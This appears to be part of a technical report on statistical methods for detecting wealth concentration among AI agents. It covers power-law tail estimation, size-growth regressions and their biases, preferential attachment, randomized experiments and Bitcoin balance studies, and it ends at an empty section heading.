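If holdings above a threshold follow a power law with tail exponent alpha, the natural logarithms of the ratios of holdings to the threshold follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/alpha. We can therefore estimate alpha by dividing 1 by the observed average. At an alpha of 1.5, the average should be 0.667.

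For the top three of the ten wallets (60, 15 and 7), the threshold is 5, the amount in the fourth wallet. The logarithms are ln(60/5) = 2.48, ln(15/5) = 1.10 and ln(7/5) = 0.34. They add up to 3.92, so alpha is 3/3.92 = 0.77. For the top five, the threshold is 3, the sum is 6.25 and alpha is 5/6.25 = 0.80.

Taking logarithms makes the estimate less sensitive than the HHI to the largest holder. If the wallet with 60 units doubled to 120, the estimate from the top three would fall only from 0.77 to 0.65. If the fourth wallet, which sets the threshold, went from 5 units to 6, all three distances would shrink and alpha would rise to 0.89, so one more unit at the threshold has about as much effect as 60 more at the top. With hundreds of holders in the tail, this matters much less.

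The formula also assumes that holdings can take any value, which is a problem for resources that come in whole units, such as graphics processors or accounts. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) generated 10,000 whole numbers of 1 or more from a power law with an alpha of 1.5, and the ordinary formula returned 3.46. (They write the exponent as alpha plus one, so the alphas given here from their paper are one lower than in print.) Subtracting half a unit from the threshold in the formula mostly corrects the error, and they found the result accurate to about 1 per cent for thresholds of 6 or more. Money counted in cents is close enough to continuous for the ordinary formula to work.

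### Log rank against log size

Many economists estimate alpha from a graph instead. They rank the holders from the largest down, plot the logarithm of rank against the logarithm of size and fit a straight line. If the tail follows a power law, the points lie close to a line whose downward slope is alpha.

The ordinary version of this method gives too low an alpha in small samples, which makes the tail look heavier than it is. Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009), in *Rank-1/2*, showed that the best simple remedy is to subtract one half from every rank:

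ln(rank − 1/2) = a − b × ln(size)

The slope b is then the estimate of alpha. They calculate that without the correction, the estimate is too low by a fraction of about (ln k)² / 4k, or about 7.7 per cent for k = 50 tail observations. In their simulations with a true alpha of 1, the uncorrected regression gave 0.924 on average and the corrected one gave 1.011.

The method's more dangerous fault is that its standard error is far too small. Regression software calculates it as if the points scattered independently around the line, but each rank depends on all the holders above it, so the points always line up well. In the same simulations, the software's average standard error was 0.024, while the standard deviation of the estimates was 0.185. Gabaix and Ibragimov prove that the correct standard error is approximately b × √(2/k).

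For the top five wallets in the invented data, the regression estimates alpha at 0.58 with ordinary ranks and 0.79 after the correction, close to the Hill estimate of 0.80. The corrected line has an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) of 0.996, and the software would report a standard error of 0.03, but the proper formula gives 0.50. An analyst who trusted the software would think that, with only five wallets, the estimate of alpha was accurate to within a few hundredths.

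For a true power law, the regression's standard error is √2 times that of the Hill estimator, so the regression needs twice as many tail observations for the same precision. It may still be useful as a check on the Hill estimate, because Gabaix and Ibragimov mention preliminary, unpublished results in which it performed better on tails that were not exact power laws. Neither method works well when observations depend on one another. In simulations where each observation included 80 per cent of the previous one, the corrected regression with 50 observations gave an average estimate of 1.49 when the true alpha was 1. Agents that run on the same model or trade in the same market may well have dependent holdings.

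### How wrong a small sample can be

The Hill estimator tends to make a tail look thinner than it is, whereas the uncorrected regression tends to make it look thicker. The Hill estimator calculates an average logarithm, which is unbiased, and estimates alpha as its reciprocal. Taking the reciprocal turns an underestimate of the average into a larger error than an equal overestimate. If alpha is 1.5, the average logarithm should be 0.667. A sample average that is 0.2 too low gives an alpha of 2.14, which is 0.64 too high, while one that is 0.2 too high gives 1.15, which is only 0.35 too low.

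The size of the error has an exact formula. The sum of k independent exponential variables follows a gamma distribution, and the average of its inverse is alpha/(k − 1). The estimate is k times that inverse, so:

average estimate = alpha × k / (k − 1)

standard deviation = alpha × k / ((k − 1) × √(k − 2))

When the true alpha is 1.5, the estimate from ten tail observations averages 1.67, with a standard deviation of 0.59. With 100 observations, it averages 1.52, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

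Multiplying the estimate by (k − 1)/k removes the bias. For the ten wallets, this lowers the top-three estimate from 0.77 to 0.51 and the top-five estimate from 0.80 to 0.64.

| Top holders used (k) | Threshold | Hill estimate | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

None of these figures is very reliable. After the correction, the standard deviation is alpha/√(k − 2), which equals alpha with three observations and is infinite with two. A 95 per cent interval for alpha from the top five wallets runs from 0.26 to 1.64. At 0.26 a single holder would dominate a population of any size, while at 1.64 a pure power law would have a Gini of 0.44. Estimates for the AITRAP arena are no more reliable, because it has 22 seats and its top tenth is two agents.

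Detecting a change in alpha is harder than estimating it once, since both estimates have errors. Suppose alpha falls from 1.5 to 1.2 between two dates, and an analyst wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The standard error of each estimate is roughly alpha/√k, so the number of tail observations needed at each date is:

k = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5² + 1.2²) / (1.5 − 1.2)² = 321

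Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance of detection. If the tail is the top tenth of the population, this takes about 3,200 agents. Smaller changes require many more. Detecting a fall in the exponent from 1.5 to 1.4 would take about 3,300 tail observations, or 33,000 agents.

This arithmetic treats the two dates as separate samples. If the same agents appear in both, part of the error is common to both estimates and cancels, so fewer agents are needed. How many fewer depends on how closely each agent's later holding resembles its earlier one, which nobody can know before collecting the data. The arithmetic also assumes that the analyst knows where the tail begins, which makes it optimistic.

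### Choosing the threshold

A threshold that is too low biases the estimate by including holders who don't follow the power law, while one that is too high leaves too few holders for a precise estimate. Gabaix and Ibragimov simulated samples of 2,000 observations from a distribution whose true tail exponent is 4. Their corrected regression gave an average of 3.44 from the top 50 observations and 2.05 from the top 500. The estimate from the top 500 was much more precise, but the true exponent was far outside its error bars.

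Some analysts plot the estimate against the threshold and choose a stretch where it seems stable, which is largely a subjective choice. Others use a fixed rule. Clauset and colleagues report that people in finance often take the largest tenth of the observations, or the largest √n. For 1,000 agents, the first rule keeps 100 holders, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 10 per cent of alpha. The second keeps 32 holders, and the standard error would be about 18 per cent.

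Clauset and colleagues propose choosing the threshold from the data. Their procedure fits alpha at every possible threshold and measures the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the greatest distance between the fitted curve and the data. It then selects the threshold with the smallest such distance. With a threshold of 3 and an alpha of 0.80, for instance, 79 per cent of the top wallets would hold at least 4 units under the fitted curve. All five do, and this difference of 21 percentage points is the largest anywhere along the curve.

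In their tests, the procedure needed about 1,000 observations in the tail to find the threshold well. They designed those tests to be hard, so fewer might be enough for a population with a more obvious break. Still, if the tail is the top tenth of agents, 1,000 tail observations require 10,000 agents, three times the number from the power calculation.

If the procedure picks a new threshold each month, alpha can change because the threshold changed, which makes months hard to compare. It is safer to choose the fraction of agents in the tail once, on early data, and keep it.

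### Testing whether there is a power law at all

The Hill estimator gives an exponent for any set of holdings, even one that looks nothing like a power law, so Clauset and colleagues add a test of fit. The analyst generates many artificial data sets, each as large as the real one, drawing values above the threshold from the fitted power law and values below it at random from the real observations below it. The analyst then refits each artificial set from scratch and records its Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. The p-value is the fraction of artificial sets that fit worse than the real data. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or less. About 2,500 artificial sets give a p-value accurate to two decimal places.

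A high p-value means only that the test did not reject a power law. Five wallets would almost certainly pass, since samples of five from a true power law often deviate from it by more than 21 percentage points.

The final step compares the power law with rivals such as the log-normal. The analyst calculates how probable each curve makes the observed data, then takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The logarithm's sign shows which curve fits better, and a further p-value shows whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. If it isn't, the comparison is inconclusive.

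Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012), in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*, point to evidence that the procedure can reject a power law even when the data were simulated from one, and they offer a simpler rule for choosing the threshold. An analyst should therefore test the chosen method on artificial data resembling the agents' holdings before trusting it to accept or reject a power law.

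### Why a log-normal passes for a power law

Suppose agents' holdings are log-normal and their logs have a standard deviation of 1.5. This population has no single tail exponent, so the Hill estimate depends on how much of the tail the analyst includes. The estimate is about 1.4 for the top tenth of agents, about 2.0 for the top 1 per cent and about 2.4 for the top 0.1 per cent.

With a million agents this drift would be plain. With 1,000 agents the top 1 per cent is ten holders, and an estimate from ten holders near an alpha of 2 has a standard deviation of about 0.7. The difference between 1.4 and 2.0 is smaller than that, so an analyst would see no reason to doubt a power law. Clauset and colleagues also found in simulations that samples of up to 100 from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution all passed the test for a power law on average. On a logarithmic graph, samples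 of 100 from each looked roughly straight.

Whether this matters depends on how the analyst uses alpha. A power law fitted to the top tenth of that log-normal population puts the one-in-a-thousand agent at 180 times the median, when the true figure is 103. It puts the one-in-a-million agent at about 24,000 times the median, when the true figure is about 1,250. An operator could use alpha to describe its current agents and be off by less than a factor of two, then use the same alpha to forecast the largest holder in a much bigger population and be off by a factor of about 20.

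Real data rarely fit a power law clearly. Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets that earlier researchers had conjectured to follow power laws, and the power law was a plausible fit for 17. The fit was convincing for only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, where no rival distribution fitted well. They could rule out the log-normal for only one data set, the sizes of web requests, and the power law failed there too. The data set closest to this report's subject is the net worth of the 400 richest Americans in 2003. They estimated an alpha of 1.3 from the 302 people in the tail, but the power law failed the test of fit, and none of the alternatives did better. Even with that many people in the tail, alpha was at best a rough summary.

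City sizes show that the unit of counting matters. Gabaix and Ibragimov used 135 American metropolitan areas in 1991 and found an alpha of 1.05, with a standard error of 0.13. Clauset and colleagues used the cities in the 2000 census and found 1.37, with a standard error of 0.08. The years and thresholds differ, but so do the units. A metropolitan area combines places that the census counts separately, such as Boston and Cambridge. Counting one large unit as several smaller ones probably explains part of the difference, and counting wallets that share a controller separately would have the same effect.

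Network scientists had a similar argument on a larger scale. Many had described networks as scale-free, meaning that the number of links per node follows a power law. In 2019 Broido and Clauset ran tests of this kind on nearly 1,000 networks and concluded that strong evidence for a power law was rare, and that a log-normal usually fitted as well or better. Critics disputed the definition of a power law more than the data. They argued that the standard was too strict, because a real network's tail may only approach a power law at large sizes, and that many more networks qualify under a looser definition that allows for this.

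That dispute is a good reason to decide beforehand what an alpha for agents is meant to measure. Alpha can show that large holdings are more common than they were last year, even if the distribution is a log-normal that resembles a power law, as long as the threshold is set at the same fraction of agents both times. It is weak evidence about the process behind the holdings, since luck alone can produce either distribution.

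### When the far tail changes last

Even a perfect estimate of alpha may lag behind events. Gabaix and colleagues studied why top incomes in the United States rose so quickly after the 1970s. In the usual model, everyone's income grows by random percentages that don't depend on its level, and young workers on new wages replace people who retire. This produces a power law in the long run. But when conditions change to favour greater inequality, the model moves to its new distribution far more slowly than American incomes did, and the upper tail moves slowest. They say the same criticism applies to models of wealth.

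An agent can become very large by luck only after many good months. If it starts with 1 unit and its log holdings rise by 0.3 in a good month and fall by 0.3 in a bad one, it needs 23 more good months than bad ones to reach about 1,000 units. If conditions improve today, the agents that will eventually make up the far tail have barely started growing.

As a rough example, suppose every agent starts with 1 unit, and its monthly log growth is random, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. Each month 10.1 per cent of agents close, and a newcomer with 1 unit replaces each one. The long-run tail exponent, alpha, is then 1.5. If the closure rate drops to 6.5 per cent, agents last longer and the long-run alpha falls to 1.2.

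| Size | Agents above it before | Agents above it in the long run | Part of the change complete after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 1.6% | 3.2% | 50% | 93% |
| 100 units | 0.05% | 0.20% | 18% | 69% |
| 1,000 units | 0.0016% | 0.013% | 8% | 38% |

After a year, the number of agents above 10 units has made half of its eventual rise, while the number above 1,000 has hardly changed. An analyst who set a high threshold to get a clean power law would be looking at the part of the population that has changed least.

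The lag largely disappears if size itself is an advantage. Gabaix and colleagues found that this scale dependence can change the tail "infinitely fast", and that type dependence, or lasting differences in ability, also speeds up the change. Kasa and Lei reach a related result for wealth in *Risk, Uncertainty, and the Dynamics of Inequality*. In their model, richer people put a larger fraction of their money into uncertain assets with higher average returns, which increases inequality and speeds up the transition.

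When agents' holdings follow a power law, a positive size slope lowers alpha across the whole tail. A slope of 0.02 stretches all differences in log size by 2 per cent a month, so the distribution remains a power law but alpha is divided by 1.02 each month. Starting at 1.5, alpha would be 1.41 after three months, 1.33 after six and 1.2 after a little over eleven.

So alpha can respond without much delay to the kind of concentration that most deserves an early warning, but it is hard to estimate precisely enough. By the earlier formula, detecting the fall in alpha at three months would take about 4,400 tail observations at each date, or 44,000 agents if the tail is the top tenth. At six months it would take about 1,100 tail observations, and at eleven months about 320. A test on the agents' growth rates uses every agent rather than only the largest tenth.

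## Whether larger holders grow faster

The direct test for a size advantage is a regression of growth on size. For every agent, the analyst notes the holding at the start of a month and at the end, then fits a straight line through all the agents:

ln(end / start) = a + beta × ln(start) + error

The left side is the agent's log growth. The intercept a captures changes that affected all agents equally that month, such as a rise in the price of a currency they all hold. If beta, the size slope, is 0.02, an agent ten times as large as another grows by 0.046 more per month in log terms, because ln(10) is 2.3.

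Growth figures must exclude owners' deposits and withdrawals. If every owner adds 10 units a month and no agent earns anything, an agent with 100 units still seems to grow by 10 per cent and an agent with 1,000 by 1 per cent. The slope of log growth against log holdings between these two agents is −0.037.

Suppose that in one month the wallet with 60 units grows to 66, the one with 15 grows to 18, the one with 4 grows to 5, the one with 7 shrinks to 6, and the other six don't change. The slope is 0.028, but its standard error is also 0.028. If the largest wallet had lost 10 per cent instead, the slope would have been −0.010. One month of data from ten agents is too little to tell whether the slope is positive or negative. A later section works out how many agent-months the test needs.

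That standard error assumes that chance affects each agent's growth independently. Large agents may run on the same model or hold the same token, so their holdings rise and fall together, and one good month for the token looks like an advantage of size. A common remedy is to fit the line separately for each month, average the slopes, and estimate the standard error from how much the slopes vary between months.

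A straight line can also miss a step, because it fits one slope to agents of every size. If size helps only agents that can afford to rent a whole server, the growth rate will be the same at every size below that amount and higher above it. Plotting the average growth rate of agents grouped by size would show the step.

### Customers, accounts and links

When a resource arrives in whole units, such as customers, accounts or links to trading partners, the analyst can look at who receives each new unit. Network scientists call it preferential attachment when holders with more links are more likely to gain new ones. They usually model the chance of gaining a link as proportional to the holder's number of links raised to a power, called the attachment exponent.

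Suppose ten agents have 60, 15, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1 customers, and no new agents join.

| Attachment exponent | Chance that the largest agent gets the next customer | Its 60 per cent share will tend to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | fall quickly |
| 0.8 | 49% | fall |
| 1 | 60% | stay level |
| 1.2 | 70% | rise |

The exponent also determines how connections are distributed in a growing network over the long run. *PAFit* (Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira, 2015) explains that an exponent of 1 produces a power law. An exponent below 1 produces a stretched exponential, which has a thinner tail than any power law. If the exponent is above 1, a handful of nodes end up with all the connections.

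If the attachment exponent is p, an agent's gains are proportional to its size raised to the power p, and its percentage growth is proportional to its size raised to the power p − 1. For agents that grow by about 10 per cent a month, the size slope is therefore about 0.10 × (p − 1). An exponent of 1.2 corresponds to a slope of 0.02, and an exponent of 0.8 to a slope of −0.02.

Some published claims that the "rich get richer" are easy to misread, because most network scientists use the phrase for any exponent above zero, meaning only that larger holders gain more units. With an exponent of 0.8, an agent with ten times as many customers as another gains 6.3 times as many new ones, so it grows more slowly in percentage terms and its relative lead shrinks. An analyst looking for early concentration needs evidence of an exponent above 1.

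Jeong, Néda and Barabási, in *Measuring preferential attachment for evolving networks*, describe a simple way to measure the exponent:

1. List the nodes that exist on a given date and count each one's links.
2. Over a short window afterwards, record which of these nodes receive each new link.
3. For each number of links, work out the rate at which a node of that size gained new ones.
4. Add up these rates from the smallest size upwards and plot the running total against size, both on log scales. The slope of the line is the exponent plus 1.

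The window has to be short because a node's chance of getting the next link depends on the size of the whole network, which keeps changing. The running total smooths out the noise that comes from having few large nodes.

They found an exponent of 0.95 for citations of physics papers, 1.05 for connections between the networks that make up the internet, 0.81 for film actors who had appeared together, and 0.79 for neuroscientists who had written papers together. The margin of error was about 0.1 for all but the internet figure, which came from a single year. None of the four is clearly above 1. *Preferential Attachment in Online Networks* (2013) reviews such measurements and concludes that exactly linear attachment is rare in real data.

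Using a short window makes the estimate less accurate. Pham and colleagues simulated a network of 2,000 nodes with a known attachment rule and compared several methods. The method of Jeong and colleagues had an average relative error of 0.337. Newman's method, which combines many windows, had an error of 0.168, or 0.016 after Pham and colleagues corrected a mistake in it. Their own method, PAFit, had an error of 0.015. It finds the attachment rates that make the whole recorded history most probable, without assuming that the rates follow a power of size. One simulation by a method's inventors is modest evidence, but it shows a clear advantage to using the full history.

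All these methods need a record of who gained what and when. As with holdings, the shape of a single snapshot is a poor guide to the process that produced it. *A Preferential Attachment Paradox* (2017) describes how preferential attachment combined with growth can produce a log-normal distribution instead of the expected power law.

### Four errors that more agents do not cure

Adding agents to the growth regression shrinks its standard error but does not reduce its bias. Four biases matter for agents' holdings. The table gives their approximate magnitudes in the example population, where log sizes have a standard deviation of 1.5, monthly growth shocks have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the slope to be detected is 0.02.

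| Source of bias | Assumption | Shift in the measured slope |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary noise in balances | Standard deviation of 0.3 in log size | −0.04 |
| Leaving out agents that fail | Agents close when they fall below 22% of the median | −0.01 |
| Differences in ability | Agents' own growth rates have a standard deviation of 0.05 a month | +0.02 |
| Comparing each agent only with itself | Twelve months of data | −0.2 |

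Three of the four are at least as large as the slope, and they do not all act in the same direction. A slope near zero could therefore mean either that larger holders have no advantage or that a bias is cancelling a real one.

### Balances that bounce back

Temporary changes in holdings can make small agents seem to grow faster than large ones. An agent that normally holds 100 units might have 135 on the last day of the month because a customer paid in advance. When it is back at 100 a month later, the regression treats it as a large agent that shrank. Another agent might have 74 units on the day of the count because it paid a bill early. When its holdings return to normal, it looks like a small agent that grew.

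The size of the bias follows from the variances. True log sizes have a variance of 1.5², or 2.25, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 adds 0.09. The measured slope is then:

(0.02 × 2.25 − 0.09) / (2.25 + 0.09) = −0.019

So the analyst estimates a true slope of 0.02 as about −0.02 and concludes that larger holders grow more slowly than smaller ones, when they actually grow faster.

To correct this, the analyst measures size a month earlier, comparing growth during March with the balance at the start of February rather than the start of March. The noise in the February balance is unrelated to the noise in the March figures, so the measured slope returns to 0.0196.

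This works only if the noise disappears within a month. If half of it carries over from each month to the next, the measured slope is about 0.010, still half the true value. Going back one more month raises it to 0.015. An analyst with daily records can also use each month's average balance, which a single payment on the last day barely affects.

### Agents that disappear

Agents that run out of money disappear from the records, and because small agents are closer to running out, the survivors make small agents appear to grow faster than they do. Suppose monthly log growth has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, and an agent's holding is 0.3 log units above the level at which its owner would shut it down. The agent has a 16 per cent chance of falling below that level in any month, and its expected log growth if it survives is 0.086. A much larger agent almost never fails, so leaving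 out failures barely affects its average.

The size of this error depends on how many agents have holdings near the closing level. If owners close agents that fall below 5 per cent of the median holding, about 0.5 per cent of agents close each month and the measured slope is too low by only 0.003. If the closing level is 22 per cent of the median, 2.6 per cent close each month and the slope is too low by 0.013, about two-thirds of the effect to be detected.

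Economists met the same problem when they asked whether small firms grow faster than large ones. In a 1962 paper, Edwin Mansfield compared firms' growth with and without the firms that left their industries. In the 1980s, David Evans and Bronwyn Hall tried to work out how much of the rapid growth of small surviving firms could be explained by the absence of failed firms from the data.

A failed agent has a holding of zero, which has no logarithm, so the regression drops it unless the analyst intervenes. This can remove most of the subjects in ledger data. Hussain, Ahmad and Rehmani (2026), in *Crypto-Microeconomics*, grouped Bitcoin addresses into 223,558 labelled entities and found that 96 per cent had a zero balance. They excluded these entities, which is reasonable for describing inequality among current holders, but a growth study that did the same would leave out every holder that had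 lost everything.

One alternative is to average ordinary percentage changes within size bands, counting a failure as −100 per cent. Another is to make a table of how likely holders are to move from each size band to every other. Wagner estimated these probabilities for wallets from Ethereum transactions and calculated that the movements would lead to a highly unequal distribution of balances. Such a table could include failures if it had a band for zero. With either method, the analyst has to distinguish a wallet whose agent failed from one whose controller moved the money elsewhere, which is often difficult.

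### Able agents are already large

Differences in ability push the slope up. Suppose all agents start with equal amounts and size gives no advantage, but agents differ in ability, which gives their average monthly log growth a standard deviation of 0.05. After 18 months, ability has added (18 × 0.05)² = 0.81 to the variance of log size, and luck has added 18 × 0.3² = 1.62. The standard deviation of log size is then 1.56, close to that of the example population, and the regression gives a slope of 0.0185. An analyst could hardly tell this population from one with a true slope of 0.02.

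If ability alone had produced the holdings in the ten-wallet example over 18 months, the regression would give a slope of 1/18, or 0.056, with every wallet exactly on the line, so even a perfect fit would not be evidence that size caused the growth.

Agents can pull ahead because of their size or their ability, and an alarm should distinguish the two because they lead to different forecasts and remedies. A size advantage widens the gap in log size between two agents by an increasing amount each month, while a difference in ability widens it by the same amount each month. In the ability example, the measured slope also falls from 0.019 after 18 months to 0.014 after 36, because luck and past growth spread the sizes out while the differences in ability stay the same. A cap on holdings would slow concentration if size was the cause, but if ability was the cause, able agents would still reach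 the cap.

Comparing each agent only with itself removes the bias from differences in ability but creates a much bigger one. In this method, the analyst subtracts each agent's average growth and average log size over the period from its monthly values, an adjustment that economists call a fixed effect. The analyst then uses a regression to test whether agents grew faster in the months when they were larger than usual.

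A two-month example shows why. One agent goes from 100 units to 135 in the first month and stays there in the second. It grew by 0.3 in log terms when it was smaller and did not grow when it was larger, so its slope is −1. Another agent falls from 100 to 74 and stays there. It also grew faster when it was smaller, and its slope is also −1. Both sequences are pure luck. A lucky month raises the agent's size only in the months that follow, so the growth is recorded at the smaller size.

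This bias shrinks slowly as records get longer. If size has no influence and luck is independent from month to month, the average estimated slope after T months of growth is −3/(T + 1). That is −0.23 after twelve months, and it takes 149 months, more than twelve years, to shrink to −0.02. If the true slope is 0.02, the twelve-month bias is a little smaller, about −0.2, but still ten times the effect sought. The bias is named after Stephen Nickell, an economist who analysed it in 1981.

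Adding the known bias back to the estimate is unreliable, because the formula for the bias assumes independent luck with the same spread every month. If the formula is wrong by a tenth, the error is as large as the slope. Economists usually correct the bias by looking at changes from month to month and using the agent's earlier size to predict them. In the example population, earlier size predicts only 1 per cent of the variation in monthly growth, so the corrected estimate would be extremely imprecise.

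### Estimating ability and size together

*Joint estimation of preferential attachment and node fitness in growing complex networks* (Pham, Sheridan and Shimodaira, 2016) takes a different approach to the same problem for counts. It assumes that a node's chance of getting the next link is proportional to the product of two numbers. One depends on how many links the node has, and the other, its fitness, is fixed for each node. The paper's method, PAFit, estimates both at once and pulls the fitness estimates towards 1. To decide how strongly to pull, it fits the model on the first three-quarters of the new links and checks how well it predicts the rest.

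They applied it to about 800,000 new posts on the "walls" of Facebook users between 2007 and 2009. A power fitted to the estimated effect of size had an exponent of about 0.43, so a user with ten times as many posts as an equally fit user could expect only 2.7 times as many new ones. When they ignored fitness, the effect of size looked stronger. Fitness explained more than size did about who received posts, though they describe this comparison as rather qualitative.

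The assumption that fitness never changes is the method's weak point for AI agents, because an owner can switch an agent to a better model overnight. The method would have to attribute the resulting growth to the agent's average fitness or its size, and it could wrongly attribute some of it to size because the agent is larger after the switch than before. Recording the date of each model change and treating the upgraded agent as a new one would reduce this error, if owners reveal the dates.

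### Giving resources at random

An experiment avoids most of these problems. If a coin toss decides which agents receive extra money, more and less able agents are equally likely to receive it, so any later difference in growth comes from the money.

Sociologists have done this with people. In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) gave money, quality ratings, awards or endorsements to randomly chosen recipients on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the review site Epinions, Wikipedia and the petition site Change.org. Healy (2014) explains in *success breeds success up to a point* that the aim was to distinguish luck and bandwagons from quality that observers cannot see at first.

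Researchers gave money to 100 of 200 new Kickstarter projects that had no funding yet. Of the projects that received a gift, 70 per cent attracted further donations. Among the other 100, 35 per cent attracted donations according to the State University of New York (SUNY), or 39 per cent according to the blogger Gaskell in *Success breeds success with crowdfunding*. On either figure, an arbitrary gift roughly doubled a project's chance of further support.

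Twice as much funding did not bring twice as much success, according to *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), a release from University College London. Stony Brook University's *study shows success breeds success* reports that greater initial success did not produce greater subsequent success at all. In both accounts, receiving something rather than nothing mattered more than the amount. This is evidence for some kind of "rich get richer" process, but not that large holders grow faster than small ones in percentage terms.

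The petition experiment was the least conclusive of the four. The team added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 petitions. Over the next two weeks, those petitions gained an average of 2.32 further signatures, and the other 100 gained 1.74. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.079). Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (*Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, 2016) repeated the test with 400 petitions of their own, all on economic inequality, and assigned each 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures.

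| Signatures assigned | Later signatures, all signers | Later signatures, excluding people who signed several of the petitions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.13 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 4.06 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 4.33 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 4.49 | 0.81 |

The trend is statistically significant only when the analysis excludes people who signed more than one of the petitions, one of whom signed 321. Even then, it took about 150 assigned signatures to produce one more. Nearly twelve times as many signatures brought 1.7 times as many new ones, which implies an attachment exponent of about 0.2. The design ruled out some ways size could help, since the assigned numbers were too low to put a petition on the site's list of popular ones.

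The same design would suit AI agents. An operator could double the balance of a random half of its agents and exclude the gift from the growth figures. With a size slope of 0.02, the log balances of those agents should grow by 0.014 (0.02 × ln(2)) more per month. If a second group received nine times its balance, making it ten times as large, its extra growth should be 0.046 per month. If both groups had about the same extra growth, the gift would have worked as a one-off boost, as it seems to have done on Kickstarter. Noise in the balances would not bias this comparison, because the analyst knows exactly how much each agent received, but agents that fail would still have to be counted.

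A cutoff rule can act almost like a lottery for those who score close to the cutoff. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* describes a study of a European grant competition that compared applicants who scored just above the funding threshold with those just below it. The two groups must have been about equally able, yet the winners later brought in grant money at about twice the rate of the losers. A credit line or prize given to agents above a fixed score would allow the same comparison.

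### Running the same market more than once

Another way to separate ability from luck and size is to run the same process several times from the same start. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this in the Music Lab study (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*), which researchers have since repeated with AI agents. The original experiment randomly divided the listeners who could see earlier choices among eight separate "worlds". Each world had the same 48 unknown songs and its own download counts, which started at zero. A song's popularity among listeners who couldn't see earlier choices served as the measure of its quality.

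The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere. Quality alone therefore did not decide success, or the same songs would have won in every world. Seeing this required comparing several worlds, because within any one world the winners seem to have won on quality.

This design is easier to run with agents than with people. Salganik and colleagues had to recruit 14,341 participants, each of whom could take part in only one world. An operator can copy an agent, with its model, instructions and balance, into any number of separate simulated markets. In the ability example, where ability accounts for 0.81 of the total variance of 2.43, the log sizes of an agent's copies in two markets would have a correlation of one third after 18 months, compared with zero if luck were the only cause.

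Copies also allow a nearly unbiased estimate of the size slope. The analyst compares the same agent in the same month across markets. Its ability is the same in all of them, so any difference in its size is due to luck. If it then grows faster where it is larger, size is the cause. Comparing across markets instead of months avoids the bias that invalidates the fixed-effect regression. However, a simulated market may lack the things that make size an advantage in real ones, such as a cloud company's discounts for large customers.

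A stronger version of the test reverses the ranking. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts showed 12,207 participants download counts that inverted the songs' true popularity. The false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole. An operator could similarly swap the balances of large and small agents. The newly rich agents will then grow faster if size drives growth, while the former leaders will start to recover if ability does.

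Researchers studying human fortunes rely on long, complete records. Norwegian tax records follow the wealth and income of the whole population over many years, including people who lose money. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues found in a 2020 study of these records that returns rise with wealth and that some people earn persistently higher returns than others. Both ability and size can apparently affect returns in the same population. The nearest equivalent for agents would be the internal records of a company that runs wallets for many of them.

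### Bitcoin balances

The closest precedent on a public ledger is a study of Bitcoin, *Do the rich get richer?* (2013). Kondor, Pósfai and colleagues used every transaction up to May 2013, about 17 million, to reconstruct the balances of 13 million addresses over time. They then measured in two ways how gains depended on size.

The simpler analysis plotted each address's monthly change in balance against its balance at the start of the month. Among addresses whose balance rose, the typical increase was proportional to the starting balance raised to the power 0.857.

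The other method treats each unit of bitcoin that an address receives as a separate event. It raises every balance to a trial exponent, then calculates what fraction of the resulting total belongs to addresses poorer than the recipient. In the ten-wallet example with an exponent of 1, a unit going to the wallet with 15 has a value of 0.25, because the poorer wallets hold 25 of the 100 units. If the trial exponent is right, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. No single exponent fitted well, but the best were around 0.8, and an exponent of zero was clearly worse. The same method applied to new incoming links between addresses gave an exponent of about 1.

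Kondor and colleagues describe this as the rich getting richer, which is true in absolute terms. With an exponent of 0.857, an address with ten times the balance of another typically gains 7.2 times as much. If the smaller balance grows by 10 per cent, the larger grows by 7.2 per cent, so the ratio between them shrinks. Consistent with this, the Gini coefficient of balances settled at about 0.985 after mid-2011, and a stretched exponential fitted the balances better than a power law did, as theory predicts for an exponent below 1.

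Even so, the study is weak evidence that size gave no percentage advantage. The exponent of 0.857 comes only from addresses that gained, and the small addresses in that group were selected partly for luck, like small agents that survived. Temporary swings in balances would push the exponent down too, and differences in ability would push it up. Losses are hard to interpret on this ledger because many addresses lost their whole balance within a month. Kondor and colleagues attribute this to users' privacy practice of moving unspent coins to a new address with each payment. The study also tracks addresses, and one person can have any number of them.

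*Mapping network structures and dynamics of decentralised cryptocurrencies* (2025), which covers Bitcoin from 2009 to 2023, found that the ten richest addresses held a growing share of the total and that the group's membership was fairly stable. That seems to conflict with an exponent below 1, under which the leaders' share should tend to fall. Perhaps size helps more at the very top than elsewhere, or conditions changed after 2013.

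A third possibility is that the largest balances belong to companies that hold other people's coins. In Hussain and colleagues' labelled data, services such as exchanges and payment processors held 75 per cent of the bitcoin. An exchange's balance grows when new customers join, even if no customer becomes richer. A ledger of agents' payments would show the same pattern if a wallet provider kept many agents' funds at one address.

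## What payment records show about money held by agents

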